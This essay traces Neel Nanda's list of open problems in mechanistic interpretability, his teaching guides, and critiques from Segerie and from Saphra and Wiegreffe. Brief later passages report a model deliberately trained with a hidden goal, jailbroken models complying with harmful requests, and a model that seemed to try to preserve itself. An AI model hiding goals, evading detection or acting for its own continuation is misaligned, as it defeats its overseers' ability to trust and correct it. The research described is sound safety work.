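In problem 3.8, rated B, Nanda asks how a small transformer adds or subtracts five-digit numbers, and whether its method resembles the trigonometry he had found in modular addition. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer model with three attention heads and found a quite different method.

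People add from right to left and carry as they go. The model has to produce the leftmost digit first, so it cannot do this. For most digits, each of the three heads examines one column: the column in question, the one to its right, and the one after that. If *d*ᵢ and *d*′ᵢ are the digits in column *i*, counting from the right, the answer digit is

(*d*ᵢ + *d*′ᵢ + *c*) mod 10.

The carry *c* is 1 if the column to the right adds up to 10 or more, or if that column adds up to exactly 9 and the next one adds up to 10 or more. Otherwise it is 0.

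This rule fails when a carry has to travel further. In 45 + 55, the units produce a carry, the tens add up to 9 and pass it on, and the model correctly puts a 1 in the hundreds. In 445 + 555, two columns in a row add up to 9. To get the 1 in the thousands, the model would need to use the units, three columns away. Quirke and Barez predicted this weakness from their analysis and then confirmed that the model was unreliable on such sums.

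Other parts of the explanation are less certain. When they replaced the output of the head for the column itself with its average, the loss on sums without carries rose from 0.05 to 3.7, which is good evidence for what that head does. They believe the MLP layer then looks up the answer in a memorised table of 60 combinations, but they did not test this. A follow-up, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), covers 49 small models that add and subtract almost perfectly, so small transformers can learn to handle long carries.

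The project began at a weekend hackathon. Quirke's report from the event, *Towards Interpretability of 5 digit addition* (2023), proposed the basic steps but included no experiments, which he blamed on lack of time and his inexperience with TransformerLens. He took the question from Nanda's grokking paper and an earlier post about it, which showed that a model learns each digit of the answer in a separate sudden improvement but did not explain why. Neither the report nor the later paper mentions the list. Nanda clearly inspired this work, but he had published the puzzle before he put it on the list. The later paper used TransformerLens for its ablations, and Quirke and Barez presented it in 2024 at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences.

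### How many problems people took up

The best record over time comes from a prediction market, Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023). Its creator counted 12 problems with existing work in July 2023 and 29 on 1 January 2025, and settled the market at 14 per cent by dividing 29 by the 200 in the title. The table has 339 entries, and 29 is about 9 per cent of those.

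By September 2025, about 20 of the first 98 entries in the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* linked to some work. These entries cover the first three areas and the start of the fourth. About a dozen of the 33 algorithmic problems had a link, including five of the seven that Nanda had marked as beginner problems, while none of the 23 problems on toy language models did. He had written that algorithmic tasks excited him less than some other areas but were a good place to practise. Newcomers seem to have used the list much as he advised, but the work they recorded was mostly practice.

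The tables miss a lot of relevant work because an entry appears only if somebody suggests it and Bailey approves it. A researcher who has never heard of the list has no reason to suggest an entry. In the same copy of the spreadsheet, the rows for numbered lists and acronyms have no finished work, though *Successor Heads* deals with both. Problem 3.27 is to find cases where direct logit attribution is highly misleading. Janiak and colleagues published one in 2023, but that row is empty. The two rows on whether dropout explains backup heads are also empty, though *The Hydra Effect* largely settled the question.

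"Existing work" does not mean a solution, although the market's title suggests it does. Contributors describe one entry as a partial solution and another as a paper that "may tackle" the problem. The counts therefore can't show how many problems people solved, and they are even weaker evidence of how many were solved because of the list.

### Small models as a guide to large ones

A more basic criticism is that small, clean problems teach little about the large models people use. Stephen Casper, who had given Nanda feedback on the introduction, argued this point in a 2023 sequence. Nanda had already raised it himself in the post on toy language models and called it a pretty valid objection.

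He gave two reasons for studying toy models anyway. Researchers might find more circuits that recur in larger models, as induction heads do. They might also learn how to reverse engineer models, for example by treating the residual stream as the central object. He was less sure of the second reason, because some techniques that work well in toy models work less well elsewhere. He guessed that enough would carry over to justify a lot of exploration, provided people kept checking.

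The first reason has some support. Gould and colleagues complained that earlier results had given "very little insight" into larger models, and presented successor heads as a component that recurs across sizes. But they found these heads in ordinary pretrained models, without needing a toy model. The heads are also not universal, since GPT-2 Large has none by their definition.

Modular addition is a better example for Nanda's side, although he guessed in the post on algorithmic tasks that the trigonometry would not carry over to other problems, because "modular addition is weird". Researchers have since found that several large language models represent numbers on circles. In an example from *A Geometric Calculator*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, the number 17 appears as 7 on a circle that repeats every ten numbers and as 17 on one that repeats every hundred. Goodfire cites Nanda's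 grokking paper among the earlier work on such circles.

Results from small models can therefore hold in large ones, but it is hard to predict which will. Clock arithmetic pointed to the circles, even though ordinary addition sounds much closer to what a language model does. Researchers still have to check each result in a large model, and as tools for large models improve, starting there becomes more tempting.

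### Out of date by 2024

In July 2024 Nanda added a notice to the introduction, writing that the list was fairly out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. He gave the example that it left out sparse autoencoders, which he then considered one of the more interesting areas. Gould and colleagues had already used a sparse autoencoder in their work on problem 2.2, a year after the list came out. Nanda hoped to write a second version one day.

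The closest thing to a successor that Nanda co-wrote is *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with 29 authors. Nanda had picked problems a beginner could make progress on, while Sharkey and colleagues discuss problems the field as a whole might benefit from prioritising. They want better methods, in theory and in practice, and a clearer idea of how to use them for particular goals. They also include social and technical questions about how the research affects the world, which Nanda's nine areas leave out.

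Martian, a company offering a $1 million prize for interpretability research, has published a shorter and blunter list. The company names four faults in current work: too much of it finds correlations instead of causes, engineers can't use it, narrow successes do not generalise, and the methods do not scale to the largest models. The prize focuses on models that write code, because one can test whether code works.

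## The teaching: glossary, guides, videos and mentoring

Anyone who picked a problem from the list still had to know what a transformer computes, how to read its activations and what a convincing experiment looks like. Nanda taught this in guides, on video and later as a mentor. In his first full guide, from December 2022, he apologised for linking mostly to his own work, explaining that the field was small and few other people were making teaching material for it.

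### What each kind of material is for

In his explainer, a long glossary, Nanda defines terms and notes where ideas come from. For example, he credits activation patching to ROME, a 2022 paper by Kevin Meng and colleagues on editing facts in a model. But two other groups had already used the technique in 2020, as *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) points out.

His annotated paper lists help people choose what to read. He wants them to pick a paper that excites them, load the model it studies, and test the main claims as they read. In the 2022 guide, he recommends that beginners read only the first half of *A Mathematical Framework*, up to where the two-layer models start.

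The coding videos are for learning by building. In one 90-minute video, Nanda writes GPT-2 from scratch. The learner then does the same in a template notebook, which Nanda expects to take two to eight hours. The notebook includes tests, so someone working alone can check each piece.

In his video paper walkthroughs, Nanda talks through a published result, such as the indirect object identification circuit, and suggests watching before studying the paper closely. One covers *A Mathematical Framework*, which some readers had struggled to follow.

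He also recorded himself doing research. In one video he trains a small model on an algorithmic task and partly works out, in real time, what it has learned. Published papers rarely show the stage when the researcher doesn't yet know what is going on. Nanda has said his most productive way of working is to plot things he is curious about until he has a hypothesis to test. He later recommended the recordings as a guide to pace, since a researcher running quick experiments should be making a new plot every few minutes.

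### The 2022 guide

Nanda's main advice in the 2022 guide is to spend at least a third of the time writing code and experimenting on models. He divides the basics into four steps and gives each a test for when to move on.

| Step | Test | Rough hours |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning basics | Train a small network to recognise handwritten digits | 10–40 |
| Transformers | Write GPT-2 in the template notebook without copying and pasting | 10–20 |
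| Tools | Do the TransformerLens tutorial and understand 80 per cent of the solutions | 10–20 |
| The field | Have a rough idea of what 80 per cent of the explainer's sections are about | 5–20 |

Nanda's estimates add up to between 35 and 100 hours. He gave them in reply to a reader who had asked, and said he was extremely uncertain about them. He kept them out of the guide because people who took longer might feel bad. He deliberately set a low bar for the first test, since beginners tend to overestimate how much general machine learning they need.

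After the basics, the learner can replicate and extend a paper, work on a problem from the list, or read around the field. Nanda suggests starting with a paper unless something else appeals more, because it is easier to get excited about a problem with some context. People who can't choose between problems could try five for a day or two each. He also warns beginners against using large models, and in his view anything above about 7 billion parameters was not worth the trouble.

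### The 2025 guide

Nanda published a new guide in September 2025. He now wanted people to learn the bare minimum, start doing research, and pick up the rest as they needed it. The basics should take at most a month of full-time work, or about 200 hours by his count. This is a maximum, whereas the earlier figures were estimates, but the preparation is hardly shorter. The larger change is that Nanda set a timetable for what comes after the basics, replacing the loose choice of routes.

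For two to four weeks, the learner does small projects of one to five days each, without worrying about novelty, and throws most of them away. A learner who has learned nothing in two hours tries another approach, and after two or three dead ends switches to another problem. Each project ends with at least an hour reviewing what went wrong. The learner then moves on to sprints of one to two weeks and decides at the end of each whether to continue. Nanda's default is to stop unless the project looks really promising.

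This order reflects how quickly people get feedback on different skills. A bug in an experiment shows up within minutes. Nanda uses "research taste" to mean the intuitions that help a researcher choose good problems and predict which ideas will work. Testing those intuitions even once can take months, so he tells beginners to ignore taste for a while and get their problems from a mentor or an existing paper. He adds that novices often become confident in their good ideas well before they learn to doubt their bad ones.

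Nanda gave 80,000 Hours an example from his own work, a project he supervised on how small networks carry out a type of mathematical task called group composition. He went in with a complicated hypothesis, found evidence for it and published. A second paper showed that the explanation was partly right but missed important things, and a third, which Nanda thinks he believes, found the same about the first two.

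The techniques changed too. Linear probes and the use of sparse autoencoders are now essential, alongside activation patching, while direct logit attribution is only nice to have. A linear probe is a classifier that tests for a concept in an activation vector *x* by computing a score *w* · *x* + *b*, with *w* and *b* learned from labelled examples.

One new exercise is to make GPT-2 Small happier. The learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them all through GPT-2, and records the residual stream at a middle layer. The difference between the two averages is a steering vector,

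*v* = mean(*x*_happy) − mean(*x*_sad).

The learner then replaces *x* with *x* + α*v* while GPT-2 generates text, and has another language model rate how happy the results sound. The strength α matters a lot, so Nanda advises trying several values. The exercise takes about an afternoon and covers caching, intervention and evaluation. It requires no theory of how GPT-2 represents happiness.

Nanda also recommends using language models as tutors. He suggests that learners give a model a review of the field, explain each technique to it in their own words, and ask for corrections. Because models tend to flatter, he recommends pretending that somebody else wrote the explanation. He told 80,000 Hours that people learning to program should write the code themselves and use the model only as a tutor, but that people trying to get an experiment done should have the model write much of the code. He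 had noticed a striking improvement in his students over about six months and attributed much of it to better language models.

Nanda expected this part of the guide to age fast. It is dated 2 September 2025, so its model recommendations, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro for reading papers and Qwen3 for experiments, are more than a year old.

### What Nanda stopped recommending

In the 2025 guide, Nanda warns newcomers about fads, which he describes as lines of work that are popular for a year or so, run into limits and then linger in the literature. His most controversial example is incremental research on sparse autoencoders, including some of his own papers. Only 14 months earlier, he had cited the absence of sparse autoencoders from his list of 200 open problems as a reason to distrust the list.

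He still thinks sparse autoencoders are a useful tool, but he objects to papers motivated only by seeing what happens when one is applied to a new task. He told 80,000 Hours about a contest at Anthropic in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Most teams succeeded, and one that could use a sparse autoencoder won easily.

Simpler methods have often done as well or better. Nanda's team compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes at detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised by "jailbreaks" that the detectors had not seen in training. The jailbroken model often complied, but its activations still indicated that the request was harmful, and a probe could detect this using very little compute. When the interviewer quoted a detection rate of 99.9 per cent, Nanda said the figure was technically true but sounded more impressive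 than it was, because people had not yet had much opportunity to try to fool such a probe.

He has also changed his mind more broadly about the aim of the field. He had hoped that researchers might understand nearly everything important inside a model, but by 2025 he thought that reverse engineering a whole model into something a person could follow was "basically doomed". He now thinks models have some understandable structure that drives their important behaviour, plus a very long tail of minor rules of thumb. Researchers can ignore the tail for many practical purposes, but not to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, since the deception might be in the part they don't understand. He used to think the field had a low chance of enormous success, and now thinks it has a high chance of medium success.

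The guide therefore suggests that newcomers instead study models that researchers have deliberately given a bad trait, such as a hidden goal, or build agents that do interpretability research automatically. Nanda also thinks the field neglects reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Most existing techniques explain how a model produces one token, but a reasoning model samples thousands, partly at random, and each affects what follows. One new approach is to delete a sentence from the chain of thought, have the model write it again, and see whether the answer changes.

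*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes this turn. It argues that interpretability methods take a lot of resources, and that judging them against methods that need few and ignore a model's insides selects for work that wins the comparison, whether or not anyone understands the model better. Nanda's position leaves some room for this objection. He told 80,000 Hours that a new technique can be worth developing while it still loses to simple ones, and that some researchers should continue to aim for full reverse engineering, though he thinks too many were doing so. But a beginner who follows his advice to try the simplest method first, and to stop if it works, will probably not attempt full reverse engineering.

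### Who came in this way

Other people soon took over part of the basic teaching. Callum McDougall wrote exercises with solutions for TransformerLens, and Nanda revised his 2022 guide so that much of the section on fundamentals became a commentary on them. McDougall's tutorials are now part of ARENA, a course on the engineering side of AI safety, and in 2025 they were the first thing Nanda recommended to beginners.

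Interpretability had become a popular area by 2023. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught AI safety courses, reports in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons. Nanda had written his quickstart guide for one of these events. Segerie also reports that 14 of the 16 final projects at the end of the ARENA course in June 2023 were on interpretability. Neither figure measures how many people came because of Nanda, since the subject is attractive in itself.

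The link to Nanda is much clearer at MATS, where he has supervised people for several years. His scholars work full-time for a few months and meet him about once a week. He thinks one of the most useful things he does is press them to drop failing projects. According to 80,000 Hours, he had mentored about 50 people by 2025, including seven who were working at leading AI companies and several others who had important government or regulatory roles. Nanda says that people new to the field often produce a paper for a top conference within three or four months.

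These are good results, but Nanda chose the people who achieved them. His application process is unusually demanding, and many applicants spend a weekend on a small research project to apply. Segerie describes the interpretability streams at MATS as among the most competitive. People who get through such a process might well have succeeded elsewhere, and nobody has published a comparison with applicants who narrowly missed out.

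The organiser of the June 2023 ARENA course later joined Nanda's stream at MATS. A commenter on Segerie's essay wrote that the biggest early influences on their interest in the field were Chris Olah's writing and a podcast with Nanda, with the essay perhaps third. A reader of the 2025 guide had been studying the subject since coming across one of Nanda's videos, but did not expect to apply to MATS. None of the counts include people who learn from the material but never join a programme.

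### Too many newcomers in one area

Segerie thought this popularity was a problem. He was responding to a post in which Nanda listed 20 ways interpretability might reduce the risks from AI, and Segerie disagreed with most of them. He accepted that interpretability was a very good introduction to AI research and used it in his own classes. But he compared it to a honeypot because it attracted technically able people to AI safety, most of whom he thought would then do more good working on something else. He added that others tried hard to get into a competitive programme, were turned down and lost heart.

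The complaint about numbers depends on Segerie's view that interpretability is less useful than the alternatives. He mainly criticises the hope of checking a model for deception by examining its features one by one. He points out that a feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at recognising guns. In his view, danger comes from how the parts work together and from what the model does in the world. He also expected that the first really dangerous models would need to reason in text, which would be easier to monitor than activations.

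The evidence since then is mixed. The contest at Anthropic suggests that looking inside a model can help uncover a hidden goal, at least when researchers have planted one and the teams know to look for it. But when Nanda's team investigated a model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself, they expected to need more sophisticated methods than they did. They read its chain of thought, varied the prompt, and found that the model was simply confused. Nanda counts this as interpretability because it produced understanding, but it is close to what Segerie recommended.

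The ARENA organiser replied that the final projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, and did not have to be about safety. Many participants chose interpretability because they had spent a lot of time around people who worked on it. By the end, some had a higher opinion of interpretability and some a lower one, while their opinion of technical safety research as a whole rose more consistently. This is a fair answer to the figure of 14 out of 16, which is weak evidence of what those people did next. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, strongly rejected Segerie's reasoning, arguing that nobody can foresee the uses of a scientific breakthrough. But he agreed, based on the numbers, that junior researchers were probably putting too much emphasis on interpretability.

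Nanda gave Segerie feedback on the essay. His fullest public answer to this kind of criticism came two years later on 80,000 Hours, where he conceded much of the point without discussing the essay. He called the field "an enormous nerd snipe", a puzzle that technical people find hard to resist, and said he expected it to attract too many people compared with other areas of AI safety, partly because its teaching materials are better. He thinks someone with no strong preference should probably choose a more neglected area, and his 2025 guide names two, AI control and scalable oversight. AI control is about limiting the harm a model could do even if it were working against its developers. Scalable oversight is about supervising models on tasks that people struggle to judge.

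He did not think the answer was to discourage people from learning the subject. Studying it takes few resources, the skills transfer, and people are less interchangeable between areas than the argument assumes. One of his MATS scholars, Cody Rushing, now works full-time on AI control. If many others have also moved to other areas, it matters much less that so many people start in interpretability, but one example can't establish that. The number of places with mentors also limits how fast any area can grow, so redirecting applicants helps only if the other areas have room for them.

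Segerie later wrote that some of his claims were no longer correct and that he was more hopeful about interpretability, mainly because of progress with sparse autoencoders and with methods for reading and steering a model's internal representations. He stood by his view of the community's priorities. Nanda was meanwhile losing some of his enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders, so their views grew closer.

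### The research before 2021

The other criticism, from Saphra and Wiegreffe, is that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability, including material by Nanda, often begin their account of the literature in 2021 or 2022. Researchers in natural language processing had been studying the insides of language models since at least 2016. They held their first dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and by 2020 interpretability had its own track at the field's main conference. In his 2022 guide, Nanda describes the existing papers as "not that many", which is true only if one leaves out this earlier work.

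Saphra and Wiegreffe explain the gap as a historical accident. Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image models, to distinguish the study of circuits from methods that highlight the important pixels in an image. This was a departure from earlier work in computer vision. But when Olah's group turned to language in 2021, researchers in that field were already studying attention heads, individual neurons and the effects of intervening on them. Many of the newcomers who followed Olah's group came from outside the discipline because they were concerned about AI risk, and they shared their results on forums that academics did not read.

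Nanda's explainer shows how hard it was to distinguish the two communities. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that he avoids a strict technical definition and says the field "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. He counts activation patching as mechanistic, but not ROME, the paper he credits for the technique. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that "mechanistic" had come to describe the people doing the research as much as their methods.

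Neglecting earlier research is unfair to the people who deserve credit for it, and it can also harm new research. For instance, academics had argued about probes for years and found that a badly designed one could appear to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. A beginner who doesn't know this may take a successful probe as proof that the model has learned a concept. Nanda now teaches probes as an essential technique, so the older literature matters more to his readers than it did in 2022.

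Nanda has accepted parts of the criticism. At a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023, he conceded that his community was not engaging with specialist language venues, and in 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that academics and safety researchers still talked to each other too little. In his newer guide, he calls accidentally repeating earlier work a common mistake and tells people to search the literature with a language model before starting. He also recommends *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, co-written by Atticus Geiger, one of the researchers Saphra and Wiegreffe credit with using activation patching in 2020.

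His teaching method makes the problem hard to fix completely. He tells beginners not to spend months reading before they write any code, and a month of basics leaves little time to read a decade of earlier papers. A literature search helps only those who know roughly what to look for. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newer community with making interpretability popular and want the two groups to work together. Academics had already begun to call their own work mechanistic, partly because students and grants were concentrated in that field.
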